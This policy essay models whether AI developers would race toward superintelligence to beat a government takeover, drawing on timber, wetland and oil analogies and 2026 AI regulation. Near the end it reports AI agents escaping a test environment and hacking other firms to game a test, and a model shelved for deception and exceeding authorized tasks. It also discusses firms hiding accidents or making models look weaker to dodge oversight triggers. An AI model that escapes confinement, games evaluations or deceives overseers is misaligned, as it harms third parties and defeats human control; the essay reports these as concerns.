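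Larsen and Dean believe that extra safeguards could reduce the error to as low as about 6 percent, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If this means 6 percent of all the company's chips, the error matters most under strict limits. A company with a 15 percent cap that secretly used 21 percent would finish about two months early, while a company with a 5 percent cap that secretly used 11 percent would finish more than five months early.

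The government's legal authority is also in doubt. The AI Futures Project believes the government could require companies to slow down with very little preparation, though some measures might need Congress. A legal objection on the project's blog is that no existing statute mentions limits on training runs, capabilities or chip use. Officials would probably have to rely on the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers, and nobody has ever used either to slow a technology. The Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the emergency powers don't cover peacetime tariffs, which suggests it would read them narrowly here too.

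### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project doesn't think a year's delay is enough. Its longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would do this mainly by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. In Gan's model, companies normally race harder when there are more of them, but under a common rule the number of companies makes no difference.

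The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. The group thinks international limits could provide years, and possibly decades, of extra time, because neither country would have to worry about the other catching up. All AI research would be public, which would make cheating easier to detect and give companies less reason to pay for discoveries their rivals would get for free. Technicians would also modify data centers so their chips could run models but not train them.

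A long agreement creates a much larger overhang than a domestic pause. By Gan's formula, if research stopped for three years while chips kept accumulating, the takeoff that followed would last only 3.6 months. The group recognizes that a collapse of the agreement could set off a very fast takeoff, and its plan includes a safeguard it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Inspectors would also have to find any "dark compute", meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement.

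Amodei is more optimistic than Lifland about domestic measures and thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. They agree on the direction of policy for the next few months, but if the safety problem is as hard as Lifland thinks, no purely American rule can solve it.

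### The rules that exist

None of the main rules now agreed or in law limits the speed of AI research.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, since September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Testing |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for companies, since June 2026 | Officials get access 30 days before release | Testing and release |
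| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Risk assessment and testing of the most capable models | Disclosure, testing and release |

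The executive order is a weak rule that became weaker. Earlier drafts included a request for 90 days of access to companies' models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the government to publish the framework for these reviews. Even a company that follows the order can use a new model for its own research while officials examine it.

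SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to give information to the public and the authorities. They could become a basis for stricter rules, and Larsen and Dean suggest that companies include their chip disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires. The EU has the strongest powers, since the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. That could reduce a company's revenue and eventually the number of chips it can buy. But an American company could keep a model off the European market and still use it at home to develop the next one.

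The White House accord comes closest to a joint commitment by the leading developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, hire outside auditors and give a board committee oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

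Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. A voluntary promise to slow down would help only a little if only one company kept it. If one of three companies cut its research to almost nothing, the other two would reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent and finish after about 20 months.

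Safety rules that don't limit speed can even shorten takeoff. If every company had to put 25 percent of its chips into safety, up from 5 percent, the racing companies in Gan's model would raise the share they put into research from 50 to 75 percent, because a safer takeoff gives them less reason to go slowly. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75 to about 54 percent, but takeoff would last just under 16 months. The model exaggerates this effect because its companies have no reason to keep any chips for customers.

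The accord sets no speed limit, but its audits might still delay releases because they take time and can uncover problems. A board committee would find it hard to approve an AI model after a damning report from its own auditor. Gan's model leaves out the audit process, so it can't rule this out. However, the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. A later release also slows takeoff only if the company waits to use the AI model internally.

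Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring the tests before internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers register each new model version with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue so that better methods don't accumulate during the wait. Such an audit would work like Amodei's waiting period, and at 60 days it might delay the end of takeoff by about four months.

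## Would developers hurry to finish before the government steps in?

Developers can often see government intervention coming, and they may change their pace before it arrives. A company that waits a month for safety gives up some profit for a better chance of benefiting from its finished AI later. If the government will probably own the AI by then, the company still loses that profit but may never see the benefit. Developers who expect a state takeover could therefore speed up their research well before it happens.

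### Takeover risk as extra discounting

Gan's model has no takeover risk, but it is easy to add. The result is an extension for illustration, not a finding that Gan has published. Suppose that in every month of takeoff there is the same small chance, q, that the government takes over an unfinished project and pays nothing for it. A company that needs T months to finish then has a probability of e^(−qT) of still owning its project at the end. The model already multiplies the company's payoff by e^(−rT), where r is the monthly discount rate. Together the two factors make e^(−(r + q)T), so the chance of a takeover acts exactly like a higher discount rate. A company's hurdle for accepting another month of delay becomes:

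hurdle = N × (r + q) + κ × (N − 1) × π

With three companies, the hurdle rises by three times the monthly chance of a government takeover. This is because each company counts only a third of the catastrophe risk its speed adds, but all of its own loss if the government takes its project.

| Chance of takeover per month | Chance over 18 months | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period |
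|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months |
| 0.23 percent | 4 percent | 8.9 | 75 percent | 15.8 months |
| 0.34 percent | 6 percent | 9.3 | 95 percent | 14.6 months |
| 0.8 percent | 13 percent | 10.7 | 95 percent | 14.6 months |

If the chance of government intervention is 0.8 percent a month, or about 9 percent a year, the hurdle passes 10.6 percent, the level it would reach if a fourth company joined the race. The companies then put 95 percent of their chips into research, the most the model allows, and takeoff shortens from 18 to 14.6 months. By Gan's equations, a much smaller chance of about 0.34 percent a month, or 4 percent a year, is enough to make the companies put that maximum share into research.

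The threshold is this low because the value of a month changes little at high research shares, from 8.3 percent when companies use half of their chips for research to 9.3 percent when they use nearly all of them. A small increase in the value required therefore changes their choice a lot. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a government takeover chance of only 0.07 percent a month would lead them to use nearly all of their chips for research.

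Real companies would probably react less sharply, because they need revenue from customers. If a company could raise its research share only from 50 to 65 percent, hurrying would shorten takeoff by less than a month and a half, to 16.6 months.

The threat of a takeover shortens takeoff more when companies would otherwise have been cautious. With only two companies in the race, a 0.9 percent monthly chance of a takeover raises the hurdle from 5.0 to 6.8 percent and the research share from 11 to 25 percent. Takeoff then lasts 22.1 months instead of 27.7. Companies under a common rule would also want to go faster, but still much more slowly than racing companies. A 0.34 percent monthly chance of a takeover raises their hurdle from 0.25 to about 0.6 percent, and they would still choose a takeoff of more than 55 months.

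### Dates, capabilities and conduct

Assuming a constant monthly chance of a government takeover is reasonable if a company has no idea when the government might act. If the company knows what would trigger a takeover, its best response depends on that trigger.

An announced takeover date gives a company a reason to speed up if doing so would let it finish in time. Suppose officials announce that they will take over every unfinished project 16 months after the Automated Coder arrives. A company that uses half of its chips for research would finish two months too late and lose everything, but raising that share to 72 percent would let it finish just in time. If the date were month 12, no company could finish before it, so the announcement would give them no reason to hurry. If it were month 24, three racing companies would already have finished, but companies following a more careful 30-month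 plan under a common rule would have to raise their research share from 7.7 to 19 percent to finish in time.

When governments announce new limits on land use, landowners often rush to act before the limits take effect. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) describes one such rush in the spring of 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. In a few months, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes a similar rush in Boiling Spring Lakes, in the same state. Landowners there began applying for permits to clear their lots as soon as a federal agency told residents that it was mapping habitat for an endangered woodpecker.

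If the government instead takes over any project that reaches a certain level of capability, a company that goes faster only gets taken over sooner. It does better to stay just below that level and sell what it has, or to make its models look weaker than they are.

This assumes that the government acts as soon as a company reaches the trigger. If officials need six months to carry out a takeover, a company that gets from the trigger to the end of takeoff in less than six months can still win. In Gan's model, a company moving at full speed is 29 percent of the way up the capability scale when six months remain. A government that slow would need to set its trigger no higher than 29 percent, or about 25 percent if the companies were already hurrying. A trigger halfway up the scale would leave the government less than three months.

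Companies can become more careful if alarming conduct, such as a serious accident or a model escaping its developer's control, would trigger a takeover. Suppose each month of delay lowers a company's total chance of losing its project by one percentage point, because slower work causes fewer accidents. The hurdle for three companies then falls by three points, from 8.3 to 5.3 percent. Their research share drops to about 12 percent and takeoff lasts about 27 months, almost as long as with only two companies. Lueck and Michael mention a related economic model, by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which companies regulate themselves to head off stricter laws.

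Under a conduct trigger, a company can also lower its risk of takeover by hiding accidents. Some landowners have apparently done the equivalent by killing endangered animals and burying them before officials find out, a practice known as "shoot, shovel, and shut up." They did so even though the Endangered Species Act allows fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison for each violation. A conduct trigger is therefore more likely to produce restraint if outsiders can detect accidents and if a company that reports one promptly is less likely to be taken over than one that conceals it.

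In Lueck and Michael's model of landowners, better detection leads to more habitat destruction, because an owner can legally clear the land before any protected animal arrives. AI companies might respond similarly if speeding up remained legal and finishing put them beyond the government's reach.

### Compensation and a place in the merged project

Compensation weakens the motive to hurry by reducing what a company expects to lose. If the government pays a fraction c of what the company's stake is worth, the chance of takeover, q, adds only q × (1 − c) to the discount rate, so full compensation removes the effect.

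Partial compensation has a limited effect when the threat of takeover is large. With a takeover chance of 0.8 percent a month, paying companies 60 percent of their stake would still leave takeoff at about 15 months, while paying 90 percent would bring it back to a little over 17. If the government paid for a company's ordinary business but not its chance of winning the prize, it would cover half of the loss in Gan's baseline, and companies would still race as fast as the model allows.

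The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so an openly uncompensated takeover is unlikely. But an unfinished project is hard to value. Paying the market value on the day of the takeover could encourage a race, because a company in the lead would receive more. If the government fixed the price in advance, it would remove this incentive, but companies might then have too little reason to keep up their projects. The government could also avoid paying by imposing rules that destroy most of a project's value without formally taking it.

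Shares and senior jobs in the merged project work like compensation. If all the companies expect to keep half of their stake this way, the threat of a takeover gives them half as much reason to hurry. But if they expect the government to put the most advanced company in charge, being ahead becomes more valuable, and that alone can push three companies to the maximum research share. A government that wants a calm takeover should therefore choose the merged project's leader without regard to who is ahead.

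Developers may also have less reason to hurry if they don't know which of them the government will exclude. *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources* (Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini, 2012) models firms that extract from a shared resource under this uncertainty. The model can account for the mixed evidence on whether such risks speed up extraction. A firm might hold back because it could be among those that remain, with fewer rivals to share the resource. An AI company that hoped to join the merged project would have a similar reason to avoid a reckless race.

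### Landowners who cut their trees early

Some of the best evidence that people hurry to avoid losing control of their property comes from Lueck and Michael's study of the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees in the southern United States. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner with a colony of these birds had to protect between 60 and 300 acres, and the lost timber could be worth $30,000 to $200,000. The rules applied only once woodpeckers had moved in, so an owner could legally cut the trees while they were still too young for the birds.

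The owner's choice comes down to a simple comparison. Cutting early pays if:

chance of restriction × loss if restricted > cost of cutting early

AI developers face a comparable choice, except that hurrying also raises the risk of catastrophe, and most of that risk falls on other people.

To test whether owners behaved this way, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. They measured how likely woodpeckers were to move in by counting the colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They also accounted for the trees' age and value, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

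Owners had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting 50-year-old trees during the period if there were no colonies nearby. The chance was 50.9 percent with 171 colonies within 15 miles, which was typical of the areas with the most woodpeckers. Going from few colonies to many lowered the average harvest age by 2.5 to 3.3 years. The results were statistically significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles but not within 5, perhaps because some owners that close were already restricted from cutting. The early cutting removed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies. The part of the state where the birds were most common had only 371 colonies left in 1990.

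The average probably includes a few large reactions. Lueck and Michael note that if just 10 percent of owners cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average age would fall by three years. One landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40. AI companies might react just as unevenly, and one that hurried could lead its rivals to hurry too.

The economist Daowei Zhang found the same pattern in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*. Owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut all of them at once. But Lueck (2004) found early cutting in data from the 1980s and little evidence of it in data from the 1990s. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and from 1995 it promised not to add restrictions if owners looked after the birds they already had. The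 timing suggests that owners stop hurrying when the threat of restrictions weakens, though it doesn't prove that these changes were the cause.

Lueck also found that protecting endangered species reduced timber cutting in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest. The government already owned those forests, so no private owner stood to lose them. An AI project already under state control would likewise have no reason to hurry to avoid a government takeover, although it might hurry for other reasons.

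### Oil under threat of nationalization

Economists have long debated a similar question about owners of oil and minerals. In 1975 Ngo Van Long showed that an owner who fears nationalization will extract a resource faster. Sinn (2008), in *Public Policies Against Global Warming*, explains the argument with an oil sheik who worries that a rival might overthrow his family. If he sells a barrel today, he can invest the profit and earn interest. If he leaves it in the ground, he gains from any rise in the price but may lose the barrel. With an interest rate of 4 percent and a 3 percent yearly chance of expropriation, waiting pays only if the price rises each year by at least 7 percent of the profit on a barrel. The two rates add up as r and q do in Gan's model.

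The sheik also needs somewhere safe to put the money. Konrad et al. (1994), in *Resource Extraction and the Threat of Possible Expropriation*, showed that Long's result depends on the owner having a safer investment available, such as a Swiss bank account. If a new regime could seize the profits as easily as the oil, selling early would offer little protection.

Insecure ownership can also slow extraction, because an owner who expects to lose an oil field won't spend money on wells and pipelines. In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (a 1997 working paper, published in revised form in 2000), Bohn and Deacon tested which effect was stronger. They built an index of ownership security in each country from its type of government and events such as revolutions and political assassinations, weighted by how well these predicted investment in the whole economy. They then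 compared the index with oil drilling, oil production and forest loss.

Oil companies drilled and pumped more slowly in risky countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in security was associated with 46 percent more drilling, and a change of that size with a 25 percent change in how fast countries pumped their known reserves. But riskier countries lost more forest. Bohn and Deacon explain the difference by how much equipment each activity needs. A person can cut down a tree with simple tools, but an oil field produces nothing until somebody has paid for the wells.

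Comparisons between countries mostly capture long-run effects. Bohn and Deacon also looked at changes within 25 countries and found that their risk index was significant in only seven. Greater risk was associated with slower oil production in four of them, but with faster production in Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security was unusually low and changeable. This fits the idea that a sudden threat makes owners hurry to use their existing wells, while a lasting one discourages them from drilling more.

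Sinn interprets Bohn and Deacon's results differently. He notes that dictatorships in their data tend to conserve oil more than democracies do, while coups and constitutional changes tend to speed up extraction. Democracy, he suggests, may make foreign investors feel safe but threaten the ruling families that own the oil. If so, those families extract faster because they feel less secure, as Long predicted, and an index based on ordinary investment would measure the investors' fears instead of the owners'. In AI, similarly, the investors who pay for data centers may not fear the same things as the executives who set the pace of research.

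### The green paradox and its critics

Sinn (2015) applies this reasoning to climate policy in *The Green Paradox*, arguing that a plan to reduce future demand for fossil fuels can lead owners to sell them sooner, which speeds up global warming. This can happen without any threat of expropriation, as long as owners expect the resource to be worth less later. By the same logic, an AI company might hurry even if it expected strict limits on research rather than a government takeover.

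Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested the idea on the Waxman-Markey bill, a climate law that the US Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. People could bet on whether the bill would pass. When the betting odds of passage rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell, even for near delivery dates. This suggests that producers were preparing to sell more before the law took effect. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised current global oil consumption by 2 to 4 percent.

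Lemoine (2013), in *Green Expectations*, found that the effect on coal reversed when the bill unexpectedly failed in the Senate, and the price rose by $1.30 per short ton. Owners who no longer feared the law had less reason to sell early. Natural gas futures prices suggested that the legislative process had been raising US emissions, but that the law would eventually have reduced total emissions if it had passed. An expected rule can thus speed up an activity at first and still slow it down overall.

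Critics of the green paradox argue that investors' reactions outweigh it. Nico Bauer of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues used two models of energy and the economy to study the period between a carbon price's announcement and its introduction. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal* reports that investors in the models begin pulling out of coal power about ten years before the price takes effect, because new plants would not have time to pay for themselves. This reduces emissions by 5 to 20 percent. The models also show a green paradox, but it is small under reasonable assumptions, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network's summary of the study.

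*The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) measures each firm's exposure to climate policy using the text of company documents. It finds that climate policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019, with the largest effect in Europe. Uncertainty about climate policy also reduced investment. These results don't contradict the price evidence from Waxman-Markey, since companies can pump more from existing wells while drilling fewer new ones.

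### Chips that companies might not buy

The same fear could make AI companies buy fewer chips, which would slow down takeoff. Gan's model can't show this because chips in the model accumulate at a fixed rate regardless of what companies expect, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect.

Suppose a data center would earn the same amount every month for five years. At Gan's discount rate, a 0.34 percent monthly chance of takeover without compensation reduces its present value by 9 percent, and a 0.8 percent chance reduces it by 20 percent. At the higher chance, a power plant that would earn steadily for 20 years loses about half its value. Fear of seizure therefore most discourages investments that pay off slowly and last a long time, many of which AI companies depend on others to make. Di Corato (2010), in *Profit Sharing under the Threat of Nationalization*, models a foreign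 company that pays the whole initial cost of a mine or oil field. Because the company can't recover this money, it has to plan for the threat of nationalization from the start. It shares the profits with the host government in return for access to the resource.

Slower growth in chips could cancel much of the gain from hurrying. If a company puts 95 percent of its chips into research but its supply doubles every nine months instead of every six, takeoff takes 16.5 months rather than 14.6. If the supply doubles only every 13 months or so, takeoff takes the original 18 months. Takeoff also takes 18 months if the supply grows at its usual rate but the company starts takeoff with 47 percent fewer chips. A company that doesn't hurry and keeps half its chips in research would need 20.7 months if its supply doubled every nine months.

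Companies can avoid some of this loss, however. Chips remain useful after a takeover, and leading developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which might simply get the government as a customer. If the government seized a developer but honored its contracts, cloud companies would have little reason to stop building data centers. But seizing the data centers as well would frighten everyone who pays for them.

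### Where AI resembles oil in the ground

Once a company has its chips running, it can shift more of them from serving customers to research within days. Its staff already know the training methods, and its latest model can start work on the next one. Like the owner of standing timber or a producing oil well, the company can use these assets faster as soon as a threat appears.

Whether a company would finish data centers already under construction is less clear, but it will probably finish the ones that are nearly ready, because it has already paid part of the cost and abandoning them would waste that money. Investors can still decide not to pay for chip factories, power plants and data centers that exist only as plans.

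Takeoff depends heavily on chips that companies have not yet installed when it begins. In Gan's model, the number of chips in use grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff. If no more chips arrived, even a company that put 95 percent of its chips into research would need 23 months instead of 18. Developers therefore can't make up for a collapse in investment by hurrying, but if the threat of a government takeover first appeared during takeoff, it would come too late to stop many of the deliveries.

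Unlike sold oil or felled timber, a finished AI can still be seized, because it remains on the developer's servers. Finishing takeoff therefore protects a company only if it can turn its success into something safer, as the sheik does with his bank account. It could pay its profits to shareholders, or investors could sell their shares while the price was high. The company might also hope that a government would hesitate to seize a firm with such a powerful AI. If none of this would work, developers would gain little by finishing early, and the threat of seizure would mainly discourage them and their investors from buying more chips.

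## What have AI companies done as intervention came to look likelier?

In 2026 several kinds of government intervention in AI went from speculation to serious proposals. If developers hurry when they expect to lose control of their projects, their behavior that year might show it. But the companies spent enormous sums to move faster while also asking the government for help in slowing down, and they could have done either because they expected intervention.

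### How the threat grew

The most hostile step was the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defense contracts. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

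The designation pushes Anthropic out of government work, which is very different from a state takeover. But a government that sees private control over a model as dangerous has a reason to want that control for itself.

Talk of public ownership began in June, when President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The administration was already discussing a stake with OpenAI but had not settled the details, according to Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that the stake might be 5 percent, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg as *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026)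 adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the other leading companies to give up 5 percent too. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

A 5 percent stake is soft nationalization at most, because it gives the government no control over research. In Gan's model, it wouldn't affect the pace either. A company that has given away 5 percent keeps 95 percent of its payoff whether it finishes early or late, so it gains nothing extra by hurrying. The talks could still make developers hurry if they expected the government to seek a larger stake later.

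Demands for full nationalization came mainly from the left. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. When some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant expropriation, and suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". The right proposed ownership stakes instead. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting these stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

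Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to go further than Trump on public ownership, also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, but in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Although such a ban wouldn't take anyone's company, a developer that expected it would still have a reason to finish its work before the ban took effect.

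Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how likely a state takeover is. An active prediction market would help, but without one we have to judge the rise in risk from events like these. Even a small risk could matter. In the extension of Gan's model, a takeover risk of about 4 percent a year is enough to make three racing companies hurry as much as they can.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has listed government action among the risks to its business. US companies going public must describe such risks in a filing called an S-1, and they usually list many because investors can sue over an omission. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's list includes the Pentagon dispute and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing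 warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warned its position on AI safety could lead to political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action".

However, the filing may not mention a government takeover. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) points out this omission and describes how officials could carry out a takeover cheaply. Control of Anthropic rests on two special shares. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither has any claim on profits. The government could seize only these two shares and argue that it owed far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for. Porcaro expects shareholders would sue, and he notes that judges might be skeptical and engineers could leave. He thinks a seizure may be unlikely anytime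 soon.

In a takeover of this kind, investors would keep their shares, which might hold much of their value if the government ran the business well. The founders would lose control and might get little in return. The threat of a takeover would therefore give the founders, who set the pace of research, a stronger reason to hurry, while worrying the investors who pay for chips less.

If Anthropic's lawyers did leave a government takeover out of the filing, they probably thought it was remote or assumed the broader warnings covered it. Neither reason suggests that the company is planning its research around a takeover. But the filing is weak evidence, because lawyers write it to protect the company from lawsuits, not to explain how executives schedule research.

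### Conduct that fits hurrying

By October, Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An amended filing a week later listed a total of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

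Many of these commitments cover years of future spending, whereas a company that wanted to finish before the government stepped in would want chips quickly. Fear of seizure should also discourage such long investments, so the size of the commitments suggests either that Anthropic and its suppliers don't consider an uncompensated takeover very likely, or that they expect enough demand to outweigh the risk.

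Anthropic also told investors that it plans to "close the loop", meaning that its AI would build better AI. Casar wants to ban this, so an executive who expected the ban would have a motive to do it before the ban took effect. But the motive Anthropic gave investors was competition, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

The timing of releases is little evidence of whether companies are rushing to get ahead of new laws. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra model in November, a few weeks before New York's RAISE Act takes effect. But leading companies release models so often that almost any new law will come soon after a release, and the act mainly requires disclosure, so OpenAI had little to gain by releasing the model before it took effect.

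Companies can also try to block a rule they dislike rather than rush to act before it takes effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side. Fear of intervention alone doesn't easily explain this split, since both companies face the same Congress.

OpenAI's offer of a stake may have been another way to reduce political risk. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes it as an attempt to ease pressure over dangerous models and over who profits from AI. OpenAI would break even on giving up a 5 percent stake if this lowered the chance of an uncompensated takeover of the whole company by about five percentage points, or about 0.3 points a month over an 18-month takeoff. A smaller reduction would be enough if the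 stake also brought friendlier regulation or more government contracts. And if every leading company gave up the same share, as Altman proposed, OpenAI would not fall behind its rivals.

### Conduct that doesn't fit

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published July 28, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it was published and later reached 1,386. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

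The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case AI progress became too fast to understand or control, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Still, people hoping to finish before the government could stop them would be unlikely to ask it to develop a way to stop them. Anthropic had gone further in June, when it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

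In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why companies had to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on the test. Amodei worried that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

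His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a company is slowing down but doesn't make it slow down.

Some companies changed their schedules. OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In those tests, the model reportedly showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized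 tasks.

Shelving a model costs a company sales, but it may not slow takeoff much. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about a month after it had planned to release the earlier model, and developers can learn from a model they never sell. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

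Anthropic's six-week delay in November directly affected the training of a new model, though it probably gained only a few days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The start of training moved from November to January, the month the RAISE Act takes effect, so Anthropic was not rushing to start before the law applied.

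The companies said they made these changes for safety and security, and didn't mention what they expected the government to do. But an executive who was hurrying to avoid a government takeover would have good reasons to keep quiet about it, so their silence doesn't prove much.

### Why companies ask for limits

The simplest explanation is that the people asking for limits are worried. Many signatories of the letter work on the models every day. In one of the personal comments in *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give the world "much-needed time" but that nobody is willing to stop alone. Anthropic's delay was also costly for a company that had just sold shares to the public.

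Others doubt that the companies are very worried. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, said he didn't think Anthropic's June appeal was a genuine call to slow down. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists a common complaint about the July letter, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop by itself.

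That complaint doesn't account for the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together. A company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, like the racing companies in Gan's model. Anthropic took this position in June. According to a summary from Fudan University, it reasoned that a company that paused alone would fall behind without making AI much safer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as taking the same position on pacing. The delay in November was a small exception.

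Companies may also need the government's permission to cooperate. Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without official support, probably because agreements between competitors to hold back can break antitrust law. But Congress may not provide that support quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the mismatch in speed between AI and politics to hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

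A less flattering explanation is that the companies want rules that protect their position. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. If everyone has to slow down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei says a benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers wouldn't have to give up commercial advantage. OpenAI helped write the July letter, according to Axios.

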